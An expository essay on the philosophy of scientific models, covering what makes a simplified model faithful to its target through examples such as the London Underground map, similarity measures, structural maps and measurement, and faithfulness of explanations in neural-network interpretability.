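# What makes a simplified model a faithful representation of a complex system

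## What it means to ask whether a model is faithful

A model is something people study in place of a system they want to know about. It may be a miniature in wood or steel, a drawing, a set of equations or a computer program. The system, or the part of it that matters, is the model's target. Nearly every model is much simpler than its target and wrong about some of it, yet engineers, economists and epidemiologists act on results from models. Philosophers of science ask what a model must share with its target to deserve that trust. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks now ask the same question about their simplified accounts of those networks.

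The London Underground map, for example, correctly shows the order of stations and which lines connect them, but it distorts distances and some directions. Its lines run only vertically, horizontally or at 45 degrees, a design Harry Beck sketched in 1931. A passenger at Leicester Square can learn from it that the next stops on the Piccadilly line are Covent Garden and then Holborn, and that a direct train runs from Holborn to Bethnal Green. According to Transport for London's *Tube trivia and facts* (2019), Leicester Square is 0.3 km from Covent Garden, while Chesham is 6.3 km from the neighbouring station, Chalfont & Latimer. The second distance is 21 times the first, but the difference is far smaller on the map because the diagram stretches the crowded centre and squeezes the suburbs. Guo (2010) points out in *Mind the Map!*, a study of how the map affects travel, that the tracks between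 Paddington and Notting Hill Gate run east-west on the map but north-south under the ground.

Passengers seem to judge distances from the printed map, even though it does not serve that purpose. Guo took survey records from 1998 to 2005, kept 18,894 trips on which the passenger had a choice of routes, and compared each route's length on the map with its travel time on the train. Passengers were about 0.42 per cent less likely to choose a route that was 10 per cent longer on the map, but only 0.19 per cent less likely to choose one that took 10 per cent longer on the train. Among people who travelled at least five days a week, the effect of map length was still 1.7 times that of travel time. Both effects are small, and they are hard to separate because routes that look long often are long.

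### Being a model and being an accurate one

Scientists and philosophers often compare models with maps, but Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Maps, models, and representation*, warn that the comparison explains little until someone says how maps represent. That means asking both what makes a diagram a map of the London Underground at all and what makes it an accurate one, two questions that people tend to confuse.

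In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg distinguish whether something is a model of a system from whether it is a faithful one. In their example, a shipbuilder who must choose an engine for a liner tows a small model through a tank to measure the water's resistance. A shipbuilder with no plans of the liner might tow an empty barrel instead. If the barrel turned out to have quite the wrong shape once the liner came into view, it would be a bad model of the liner, but still a model of it.

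Their other example has numbers in it. A stunt planner wants a car to jump across a half-open drawbridge, and imagines a sphere flying between two ramps in a vacuum. Newtonian mechanics gives the lowest speed at which the sphere clears the gap:

v = √( g · l · (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the bridge and α the angle at which its two halves stand open. For a bridge of 60 metres open at 20 degrees, the formula gives about 7.4 metres per second. If somebody mismeasured the angle and it is really 40 degrees, the car needs about 11.8 metres per second, so at 7.4 it falls into the Thames. We can call the calculation wrong because it was still about that bridge.

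The barrel, the sphere and the Tube map all let people draw conclusions about one thing by reasoning about another. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, a term from Swoyer's *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991). It sets models apart from mere labels. Contessa's *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* contrasts the Tube map with the Underground's logo, which also stands for the railway but can't be used to work out a route.

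Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know what conclusions it supports and why, and knowing what the model stands for doesn't tell them that. Some philosophers think that representing something just means standing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses a proposal by Callender and Cohen, on which a salt shaker can represent Madagascar as soon as someone stipulates that it does. Perhaps it can, but no one learns anything about Madagascar from the shaker alone. That takes a further rule, for example that the pepper mill is Mozambique and that right on the table means east on the globe. If the shaker is to the right of the mill, we can then correctly conclude that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. Callender and Cohen answer that usefulness is a practical matter, separate from whether the shaker represents Madagascar, and they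 may be right about the word "represent".

Contessa calls an inference from a model valid if it follows from the user's interpretation of the model, and sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. No line on a 1930s Tube map joins Euston directly to Oxford Circus, so a reader may validly infer that no direct train runs between them. That inference is unsound today because Victoria line trains now run directly between the two stations. The old map is about the present network but misrepresents it, because a conclusion that follows from the map is false.

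Science has many models that misrepresent their targets. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model spread the positive charge of an atom evenly through its whole volume. If the model were right, a thin gold foil would barely deflect alpha particles, which are fast and positively charged. In 1909 Geiger and Marsden found that the foil deflected about one particle in 20,000 by an average of 90 degrees. If only accurate models counted as models, Thomson would never have had a model of the atom, and it would be hard to say what the experiment had refuted. An account of representation therefore has to allow for misrepresentation.

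A theory of representation also has to respect its direction. A photograph of the cracks in an aeroplane's wing represents the wing, but not the other way round. Nguyen and Frigg allow that representation may run both ways in special cases; they ask only that a theory not imply that it always does. This requirement is a problem for defining representation as likeness, because if the photograph is like the wing, the wing is equally like the photograph.

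Accuracy comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. An error of 5 millimetres is small for an architect's model but far too large for a model of a molecule. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is wrong about the orbits, but it gives the planets' positions in the night sky accurately enough that navigators and surveyors could keep using it. A model is therefore faithful when its target really has the features or relations that the modeller claims the model preserves, within a stated tolerance.

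Contessa treats the current Tube map as completely faithful by this standard, because the spatial relations among stations lie outside its scope and so it cannot get them wrong. The designer may leave distance out of the map's scope, but Guo's passengers still judge distance by looking at the map, and on their reading it misrepresents.

### What an equation has to preserve

Many models are equations. For these, faithfulness is a mathematical question about which features of a physical system the equation must preserve for results about the equation to hold for the system.

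Nguyen and Frigg (2017), in *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature*, use the example of a rabbit population that doubles with each new generation, every six months. The rule is nₜ₊₁ = 2nₜ, where nₜ is the number of rabbits in generation t. They follow the philosophers Bueno and Colyvan in dividing the use of such a rule into three steps. First, someone counts the rabbits to get a number. The second step is pure arithmetic, in which repeated doubling takes 2 to 4, 8, 16 and, after two years, 32. Finally, the modeller interprets 32 as a claim about how many rabbits there will be.

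That last step is safe only if counting a generation and doubling the count gives the same number as waiting for the next generation and counting that. (Mathematicians call a map that preserves relations or operations in this way a homomorphism.) If the condition holds at every step, the result is true of the rabbits, regardless of what they weigh or which of them are related. If it fails, the arithmetic is still correct, but the conclusion about the rabbits is false. The condition will eventually fail, because the rule turns one pair into 2,097,152 rabbits over ten years, and the food would run out long before there were that many. Nguyen and Frigg say that in such a case the mathematics still applies to the population, but unsuccessfully, which is the same distinction as that between representing and representing accurately.

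They add that counting the rabbits already depends on a description of them. Rabbits in a field are animals, not a mathematical structure, so someone has to describe them as separate individuals in separate generations before the equation has anything to preserve. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *A robustly inferential conception of the role of mathematics in science*, focuses on reasoning instead. On this account, the mathematics picks out certain inferences, and these must lead from truths to truths if the representation is accurate in all respects.

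### Networks, causal models and interventions

In mathematics, a map is a function that assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. Numbering the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26 is a map, and since no two letters share a number, one can recover each letter from its number. Sorting the letters into the first and second halves of the alphabet is also a map, but thirteen letters share each label, so the label doesn't identify the letter. Simplified models mostly depend on many-to-one maps like this, because many detailed states of the target count as one state of the model.

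An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another in stages, called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, called its activation. In the simplest designs, a unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so researchers have to look for it.

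A very small network shows the parts. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two units in its middle layer:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = a − 2b

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, when both inputs are 1, a is 2 and b is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

A causal model is a set of variables. Some, such as a network's inputs, get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has a rule that computes its value from other variables. The little network is a causal model with five variables. So is a simple account of a barometer, in which air pressure sets both the position of the needle and the chance of a storm. An intervention fixes a variable's value, or replaces its rule, and lets the rest of the model run as before. Pushing the needle down by hand brings no storm, although a falling needle often comes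 before one. Interventions can therefore distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect. In the network, fixing b at 0 while both inputs are 1 changes the output from 0 to 2, so b cancels the 2 coming from a. Researchers can intervene in a large network in the same way, since each activation is a number in a computer's memory that they can overwrite. The theory of causal abstraction uses the effects of such interventions to compare a detailed causal model with a simpler one.

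### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They trace the term to work by Harrington and colleagues in 1985, and complain that later authors often confused the two properties or did not name the one they were testing.

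Even for a very small network, an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Take a second network, with c = max(0, x₁ − x₂), d = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and output c + d. It gives the same output as the network above on all four possible inputs. "It subtracts each input from the other and adds up whatever is positive" describes the second network correctly but is false of the first, where no unit computes a difference. Someone who saw only inputs and outputs would find the description equally convincing for both. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption without defending it, and the example counts against it.

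Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a plausible explanation comes from a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for another system's decisions. The reasons may read well, but nothing in the set-up connects them to how that system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be one in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of this kind, and takes the explanation for the system's actual grounds.

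An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional tool that highlights words in a text to explain a system's answer. The tool highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

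They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether the explanation matched the process would not need it. This is a good argument about large trained networks, but it has less force for networks built by hand, like the two above, because their builders know the right answer in advance.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and they argue that it must therefore depart from the real process for some inputs. But an explanation can leave things out without being wrong, as long as whoever offers it has stated what it covers. The Tube map omits nearly everything about the railway, yet nothing false follows from it on its usual reading. The record they cite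 supports their pessimism better, since researchers looking for counterexamples found inputs on which one method after another failed. They prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes or no. A method might be faithful enough for a system that sorts film reviews but not for one that answers questions, or it might be reliable only on one group of similar inputs.

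## Similarity between model and target

Similarity works better as a measure of a model's accuracy than as a definition of what it is to be a model of something, though it can measure accuracy only after someone has said what to compare. The idea that a model has to be similar to its target seems a natural generalisation from cases like a small wooden copy of a liner, which a shipbuilder can learn from because its hull has the liner's shape. It would also explain surrogative reasoning, since if the two share their properties, what someone finds in the model will hold of the target. But philosophers who used similarity to define what it is to be a model of something had to amend the definition twice, and it still failed.

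### From bare similarity to Giere's hypotheses

The simplest similarity account holds that a model represents a target if and only if the two are similar. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had objected to the same idea about pictures. Similarity is symmetric, so if a photograph represents a cracked wing because the two are similar, the wing would also represent the photograph. Similarity is also reflexive, so everything would represent itself, but hardly anything does.

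Goodman also observed that any two things are similar in some respect. *Similarity and Scientific Representation* (Toon, 2012) illustrates this with the letters "D.N.A." printed in a copy of Crick and Watson's paper on the structure of the molecule. The printed letters and the molecule both contain carbon, and one can mention both in the same sentence. If similarity were enough, the letters would be a model of DNA, and so would nearly everything else.

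The obvious repair is to say that a model represents a target if and only if the two are similar in the relevant respects and to the relevant degrees, so irrelevant similarities such as carbon content no longer count. Ronald Giere, the account's best-known defender, gave the example of a Newtonian model in which two particles attract each other with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The Earth and the Moon are similar to the particles in position and velocity, and the degree of similarity is "very close".

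But two things can be similar in the relevant respects without either representing the other. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not set out to draw anyone, so Putnam denied that it had made a picture of him. Nguyen and Frigg add that a passer-by might still see the trail as a picture of Churchill, but then it represents him because of the passer-by's interpretation, not the likeness alone.

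The amended definition also makes misrepresentation impossible. A model that differs from its target in the respects that matter, as Thomson's plum pudding model did, doesn't meet the definition and so doesn't represent the target at all. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez lists this as one of five arguments against reducing representation to similarity, all from a 2003 paper.

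Poznic (2015), in *Representation and Similarity*, points out that Suárez's argument covers two mistakes. One is to pick the wrong target. If a stranger happens to look like Pope Innocent X, it is wrong to take Velázquez's portrait of the Pope for a portrait of the stranger, but defining representation as likeness doesn't explain why. The other is to represent the right target slightly inaccurately, as Newtonian mechanics does with the motions of the planets. Poznic replies that similarity comes in degrees, so a Newtonian model can be similar enough to the solar system to represent it. This is a reasonable answer for models that are slightly inaccurate, but it doesn't work for Thomson's model of the atom unless the required degree of similarity is so low that almost any model would reach it.

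Giere's solution was to include the model's user in the definition. In his account, a model M represents a target T if and only if someone uses M to represent T by proposing a hypothesis that the two are similar, in certain respects and to certain degrees, for some purpose. Since the hypothesis can be false, Thomson's model represents the atom even though it misrepresents it. The user also determines which of the two represents the other. The ant's line in the sand does not represent Churchill, because the ant proposed no such hypothesis.

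Models of things that don't exist remain a problem for accounts based on similarity. Nineteenth-century physicists built mechanical models of the ether, a medium they thought carried light. If there is no ether, those models can't be similar to it.

Toon argues that Giere's conditions are too weak even for ordinary targets. Suppose a buyer inspects one car in a showroom and asks about another. The salesperson explains that both came off the same production line, so the buyer concludes that the second car is like the first in engine size, fuel mileage and top speed. The buyer has a purpose and a hypothesis about stated similarities, but has only compared two cars, and neither represents the other.

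Requiring that the model also stand for its target might help. In reply, Toon imagines someone who picks toy blocks at random to stand for the molecules in a chemical reaction. The block for methane happens to be a tetrahedron, the shape of the bonds in a methane molecule. The user could notice this, even write it down, and still use the block only as a counter. The block becomes a rough scale model only when the user starts to read its shape as the molecule's shape.

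By this stage similarity contributes little to the definition. Giere conceded that exploiting similarities is probably not the only way to represent something with a model, and Nguyen and Frigg conclude that the user's intentions are now what make the model represent its target. They think similarity is better suited to judging accuracy. The user specifies in what respects model and target are supposed to be alike, and the model is accurate if they are alike in those respects.

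### Scoring similarity by counting features

To use similarity in this way, one needs some means of measuring it. The psychologist Amos Tversky devised a measure for people's everyday judgements of likeness. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, describes each object by a set of features and defines the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features of a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β set how much each term counts.

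Unlike a distance, this score can depend on the order of comparison. Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. The formula allows for this. Suppose that the countries share three features, that North Korea has one of its own and China has five, and that f counts features. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. So similarity need not be symmetric, although this does not answer Goodman's point that everything is similar to itself.

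*Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg, 2012) adapts the formula to models. Its main example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, who used dimes and nickels on a chessboard to represent residents from two racial groups. Each resident prefers at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to be from their own group, so a coin with eight neighbours stays put if at least three are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square when its turn comes. In a computer version with 2,000 agents on a grid of 51 by 51 squares, a random arrangement became segregated and stopped changing after 14 steps. Philadelphia is also segregated, but its streets don't form a perfect grid and its residents don't all have the same simple preferences.

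Weisberg divides features into attributes, which are states and patterns such as clustering, and mechanisms, the rules that produce them. Let the subscripts a and m mark the two kinds, and let |X| be the number of features in a set X. With every feature and every term weighted equally, the score is

S(m, t) = (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ|) / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| + |Mₘ − Tₘ| + |Tₐ − Mₐ| + |Tₘ − Mₘ|)

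The similarity score is the number of features the model and target share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A score of 1 means they agree on every feature on the list, and a score of 0 means they share none.

Suppose there are two models of an invented town. Model A is a simple chessboard model like Schelling's. Model B includes more of what causes people to move but gets the resulting pattern largely wrong.

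| Feature | Kind | Town | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbourhoods belong to one group | attribute | yes | yes | yes |
| Small clusters grew into large ones | attribute | yes | yes | no |
| Borders between clusters have stopped moving | attribute | yes | yes | no |
| Homes lie on a regular grid | attribute | no | yes | no |
| Whole districts stand empty | attribute | no | no | yes |
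| Households differ in the neighbours they accept | mechanism | yes | no | yes |
| Lenders refuse buyers in some districts | mechanism | yes | no | yes |
| Rents limit where households can move | mechanism | yes | no | yes |
| All households follow one rule | mechanism | no | yes | no |

Model A shares three features with the town, adds two that the town lacks and omits three that the town has, so it scores 3/8, or about 0.38. Model B shares four, adds one and omits two, so it scores 4/7, or about 0.57. If every feature has equal weight, B is more similar to the town.

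Schelling, however, only wanted to know whether mild preferences could segregate a city. Weisberg calls this how-possibly modelling, where any plausible mechanism will do as long as it reproduces the pattern. For this aim only the shared attributes and the model's surplus attributes count:

|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ|)

Model A now scores 3/4 and model B 1/2. Their ranking has reversed, as it should, even though the town and both models are unchanged. An official who wants to know what a change in lending rules would do needs model B, since model A has no lenders. But the how-possibly formula gives scores that are too high, because it ignores the attributes that a model misses. For example, a model that reproduced only one of the town's three attributes and added none of its own would score the maximum of 1.

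The ranking can also change with how we count attributes. With equal weights again, we can split each of the town's three attributes into three finer ones, so that a model with the original attribute has all three and a model without it has none. Model A then scores 9/14, or about 0.64, and model B scores 6/13, or about 0.46. Giving each finer attribute a third of the original weight would restore the old scores, but someone has to decide that this is the right correction.

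Weisberg accepts that the list of features used to compare a model with its target depends on context and on scientists' earlier practice. Goodman had argued that every measure of similarity depends on context. For example, a red square is more like a green square in shape but more like a red circle in colour. Weisberg considers this dependence a strength because scientists who know all the same facts may still disagree about how good a model is, and they can find out why by writing down the features and weights they use. Well-developed theory can indicate which features deserve extra weight. In much of biology and social science it can't, and Weisberg expects reasonable people to choose different weights, so a similarity score can't by itself settle an argument between them.

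### Close values and identical features

The table above has only yes and no answers, but models usually give numbers, and those numbers are rarely exactly right. In 2015 Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, asked what it means for a model to share a feature with its target in such a case. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, reports her example of a parameter that is off by 0.1 because of a measurement error. If sharing means having the identical feature, the model and target don't share the parameter's value. One can still say that both share the feature of "having a value within 0.1 of the true one", but Parker thought it more natural to say that they have similar features.

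Strict identity makes the score sensitive to small errors. Suppose we replace the first attribute in the table with the average share of a household's neighbours who belong to its own group, and this share is 78 per cent in the town and 74 per cent in model A. This error of four percentage points turns one shared feature into one surplus feature and one missing feature. Model A's score with equal weights then falls from 3/8 to 2/9.

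Weisberg replied to Parker that quantities within some threshold of each other count as shared. Khosrowi asks where the threshold comes from. For a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, we can use physics to work out how closely its shape must match that of the real aircraft. But for a simulated stock market, we have no theory for working out how accurately to set the speed at which traders learn. Parameters also don't always have separate thresholds, because even a perfect value for learning speed may not help if the traders' attitude to risk is badly wrong. This is also a problem for Weisberg's sum, which gives credit for an accurate learning speed even when the attitude to risk is wrong.

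Counting shared features was meant to explain why some models succeed, so defining a value as close enough whenever the model succeeds would make the explanation circular. Thresholds also make little sense for features that aren't quantities, such as the T-shape of a junction between DNA strands. Calling such features shared when they are sufficiently similar is more natural, but it defines similarity in terms of itself.

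Khosrowi gives up the search for a single meaning of "shared". For a model and its target to share a feature, quantities may need to be close, categories identical and vaguely defined shapes similar, while complex structures may need to be isomorphic. The requirements also depend on the model's aim. A social scientist who wants to predict the size of an intervention's effect may need a model with the right mechanism and accurate parameters, while one who wants a rough causal picture may need only the main causes and the correct direction of each effect. On this account, similarity is one way to share a feature among several, rather than something defined by shared features.

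This is more believable than a single rule, and it gives modellers some guidance before they know whether a model works. Khosrowi admits that it doesn't remove the threat of circularity where people understand the target poorly. In the stock-market case, modellers may learn how similar a model must be to its target only by trial and error.

Similarity is also hard to explain when the model is abstract. Giere's two Newtonian particles are not located in space, so it is unclear how they can have positions or velocities similar to the Moon's. An astronomer can still compare the values calculated from the model with measured ones. Other models may resemble their targets in how their parts are arranged, and accounts based on structural maps start from this kind of similarity.

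Similarity can still serve as a standard of accuracy once the user has specified in which respects the model must resemble its target, and how closely. For example, observation can show whether the Earth and the Moon move as Giere's model predicts, to within a stated error.

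## Maps that preserve structure: isomorphism and homomorphism

A family and a shelf of books can have the same arrangement, even if they have little else in common. Structuralists about representation hold that a model shares such an arrangement with its target, and they use mathematical maps to define this sharing precisely. The approach helps with abstract models, because numbers can be in the same order as distances without having locations. It also suggests why mathematics is useful in science, at least to those who think mathematics is the study of structures. As a standard of accuracy, it is more exact than a similarity score, but it works only once someone has decided, on other grounds, what the model is about and which of the target's relations matter.

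### Structures and the maps between them

A structure is a non-empty set of objects U, its domain, together with a set R of relations on those objects:

S = ⟨U, R⟩

A relation here is just a list of the objects that stand in it. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in a survey of theories of representation, give the example of a domain {a, b, c} with the relations r₁ = {a} and r₂ = {⟨a, b⟩, ⟨b, c⟩, ⟨a, c⟩}. The objects might be books or iron rods, the property r₁ might be greenness, and r₂ might be "larger than" or "hotter than", but the structure is the same in every case.

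To compare two structures, let f be a function from the objects of the target A to those of the model B, and pair each target relation Rᴬ with a model relation Rᴮ. The function is an isomorphism if it is one-to-one, reaches every object in B, and satisfies

Rᴬ(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if Rᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

for every relation and all objects. Nguyen and Frigg compare a grandfather, his daughter and her son with three books of different lengths. If we send the son to the shortest book, his mother to the next and the grandfather to the longest, one person is a descendant of another exactly when the first person's book has fewer pages.

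An embedding meets the same conditions except that it may leave some objects in B unused. If the shelf had a fourth, even longer book, the family would no longer be isomorphic to the books, but it could still be embedded in them.

A homomorphism only has to preserve relations in one direction, and it may send several objects to one:

if Rᴬ(a₁, …, aₙ), then Rᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

Suppose Gwen has two daughters, Ann and Beth, and Ann has a son, Carl. A map assigns 1 to Gwen, 2 to Ann and Beth, and 3 to Carl, and pairs "is a parent of" with "is one less than". Every parent's number is one less than the child's, so this map is a homomorphism. But Beth's number is also one less than Carl's, so anyone inferring parenthood from the numbers would wrongly conclude that Beth is his mother.

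Plain homomorphism is so weak that every structure has one to a single point. We can map all four people to a point p that bears the parent relation to itself. Whenever one person is a parent of another, both map to p, so their images also stand in the relation. The same construction works for planets or molecules, and with any number of relations, so we learn nothing about the target from the existence of a homomorphism to this model.

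To rule it out, we can require the map to reflect relations as well as preserve them:

if Rᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)), then Rᴬ(a₁, …, aₙ)

The point's relation to itself would then require all four people to be parents of one another and of themselves. The numbers fail this test too, because of Beth, but they pass if we pair "belongs to an earlier generation than" with "is less than". Ann and Beth still share a number, but this causes no error because they stand in the same generational relations to everyone. In general, a map that preserves and reflects a relation can merge two objects only if replacing one with the other never changes whether the relation holds. A many-to-one model can therefore leave out a great deal and still represent the relations it covers accurately.

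A surjective map also reaches every object in the model. Without this requirement, the model could contain a 4 for a generation that doesn't exist. Surjectivity alone does not exclude the single point, because a map to one point reaches that point.

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, bases a theory of representation on homomorphism and requires all three conditions. Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, point out that logicians normally use "homomorphism" to mean only the preserving condition. Bartels calls reflection "faithfulness", which is narrower than the faithfulness of a model as a whole. Bartels also considers a weaker version, in which a relation in the model needs to hold for only some of the objects it stands for. On that reading, 2 being one less than 3 means that somebody in the second generation is a parent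 of somebody in the third, which is true.

In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, Swoyer explains surrogative reasoning in terms of shared structure. Each of Swoyer's maps comes with lists of the relations it preserves and those it reflects, so users know in which direction they can safely draw inferences.

Partial isomorphism is for cases in which some of the facts are unknown. In a partial structure, each relation sorts tuples of objects into those that stand in it (R₁), those that do not (R₂) and those for which the matter is open (R₃). A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one map between the whole domains that satisfies

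R₁ᴬ(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if R₁ᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))
R₂ᴬ(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if R₂ᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

For example, scholars may know that manuscript Q is a copy of P, be unsure whether S is a copy of Q, and have ruled out every other pairing. A diagram with a dot for each manuscript, a solid arrow for the known copy and a dotted arrow for the possible one is partially isomorphic to what they know. If they learn whether S is a copy of Q, they can make the dotted arrow solid or erase it.

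### What numbers preserve in measurement

Measuring length means mapping physical objects to numbers. Suppose we have a stock of straight, rigid rods. We can lay two side by side to compare them, or end to end to make a longer one. Write a ≿ b when rod a is at least as long as rod b, and a ∘ b for a joined to b. A scale of length is a function f that gives each rod a positive number, such that

f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≿ b
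f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

So f preserves and reflects the order of the rods, and joining rods corresponds to adding their numbers. Different rods of equal length have the same number, so f is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism.

Suppose rod a is 3 inches long, b is 2 and c is 5. We can work out from these numbers, without touching the rods again, that a and b laid end to end will match c. The conclusion is the same in centimetres, where the numbers are 7.62, 5.08 and 12.7. Every other scale that meets the two conditions also differs from inches only by a constant factor, because comparing rods settles every ratio of lengths. For example, if ten copies of a rod laid end to end are longer than 25 copies of a unit rod and shorter than 26, the rod's number must be between 2.5 and 2.6 times the unit's number. A hundred copies would narrow that range to a hundredth of the unit's number. We are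 therefore free to choose only the number for the unit.

Rod a is one and a half times as long as rod b whatever unit we use, but whether a's length is a whole number depends on the unit, which is a convention. Using addition to represent joining rods is also a convention. If we replace each length in inches with 2 to the power of that length, b becomes 4, a becomes 8 and c becomes 32. The order is unchanged, and joining rods now corresponds to multiplying, since 4 × 8 = 32. This scale keeps all the information in the original lengths, though nobody measures rods this way.

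The ratios are meaningful only because we can join the rods. If we could only compare their lengths, any three increasing numbers would represent b, a and c equally well. The Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, has this limitation, so a mineral rated 10 is not necessarily twice as hard as one rated 5.

Whether a suitable f exists depends on the objects. A litre of water and a litre of alcohol make less than two litres when mixed, so volume doesn't add under mixing. Even lengths may have no suitable f when we judge them by eye. Rod a may look the same length as b, and b the same length as c, although c looks longer than a. No function can match these judgements, because the first two require all three rods to have the same number and the last requires c's number to be higher than a's. To get a scale, we have to treat some of the judgements as errors.

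### One equation, two systems

The angle θ of a pendulum that swings only a little obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = −(g/ℓ) θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ the pendulum's length. Now take a circuit in which a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through a coil, or inductor, of inductance L, with no resistance. The charge q on the capacitor obeys

d²q/dt² = −(1/LC) q

The pendulum and the circuit both follow the equation d²x/dt² = −ω²x, so x oscillates with a period of 2π/ω. This period is 2π√(ℓ/g) for the pendulum and 2π√(LC) for the circuit. A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.0 seconds to swing there and back, and the charge in a circuit with a 10-henry inductor and a 0.0102-farad capacitor also takes about 2.0 seconds to complete a cycle. With a suitable vertical scale, a graph drawn for the pendulum also fits the circuit.

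If being isomorphic to something were enough to represent it, every model of the pendulum would also be a model of the circuit. Bernhard Riemann would also have discovered general relativity, since he studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen expected such unintended matches to disappear as scientists considered larger parts of the world. Frigg and Nguyen object that today's models of circuits are already about circuits, whatever future science finds.

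According to Bartels, a model's potential targets are all the structures with a suitable homomorphism to it. Someone's intention, or a causal link, selects the actual target. If that target is not among the potential ones, the model misrepresents it.

Pero and Suárez reply that the selection alone now determines what the model represents, since it can make a model represent something whether or not there is a homomorphism. They add that some mistakes can't be described in structural terms. If someone takes the pendulum graph for a graph of the circuit, comparing structures won't reveal the error, because the graph matches both systems perfectly. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, denies that there is a wrong target here. Users can apply a model to whatever they like, just as they can use a photograph of a grandmother to represent her sister, and the result is then correct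 or incorrect of the new target. For Ghins, using a graph for something its maker didn't intend is at most a breach of convention, like calling a mouse a "rat". Ghins still thinks that successful representation requires some transfer of structure, but agrees that this is far from sufficient. Both sides therefore accept that something other than structure determines which system a model is about.

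### Models that distort

Pero and Suárez distinguish three ways for a model to be inaccurate. It abstracts when a relation holds in the target but its counterpart fails in the model:

Rᴬ(a₁, …, aₙ) and not Rᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

It pretends when the reverse is true:

not Rᴬ(a₁, …, aₙ) and Rᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

A model simulates when it leaves out a relation that holds between real objects and adds one that doesn't hold between those same objects. In the pendulum equation, for example, every swing takes the same time, however wide it is. A real pendulum takes about 0.7 per cent longer to swing 20 degrees to either side than to swing 5 degrees. The model leaves out the fact that the wide swing takes longer than the narrow one, and wrongly makes the two equal in duration.

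A homomorphism forbids exactly abstraction, the omission of relations that hold in the target. On its own, it oddly allows a model to invent relations, which is pretence and is exactly what reflection forbids. Because nearly all models abstract, Pero and Suárez conclude that even homomorphism is too strong a condition for representation.

This objection is convincing against a definition of representation but less so as a complaint about accuracy, because a model abstracts in their sense only if the omitted relation was one of those meant to be compared. Ghins stresses that scientists begin by selecting a few properties of a thing and ignoring the rest, and a modeller who never meant to compare the durations of swings has not got them wrong. But selection cannot excuse every failure. Pero and Suárez discuss a model that treats a gas as a collection of tiny elastic balls. It predicts that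 the gas's viscosity depends on the size and shape of its container, whereas in experiments viscosity depends on density and temperature. For anyone who wants to know about viscosity, that is an error.

Partial structures are of limited help. Ghins follows da Costa and French in using them for the analogy between billiard balls and gas molecules, where some properties carry over, some do not, and others are undecided. Otávio Bueno and Steven French argue that partial structures are meant for mismatches between model and target. But we know that the model is wrong about the pendulum's unequal swings, so they are not an undecided case. Frigg and Nguyen doubt that the approach can deal with models that distort their targets rather than leave gaps.

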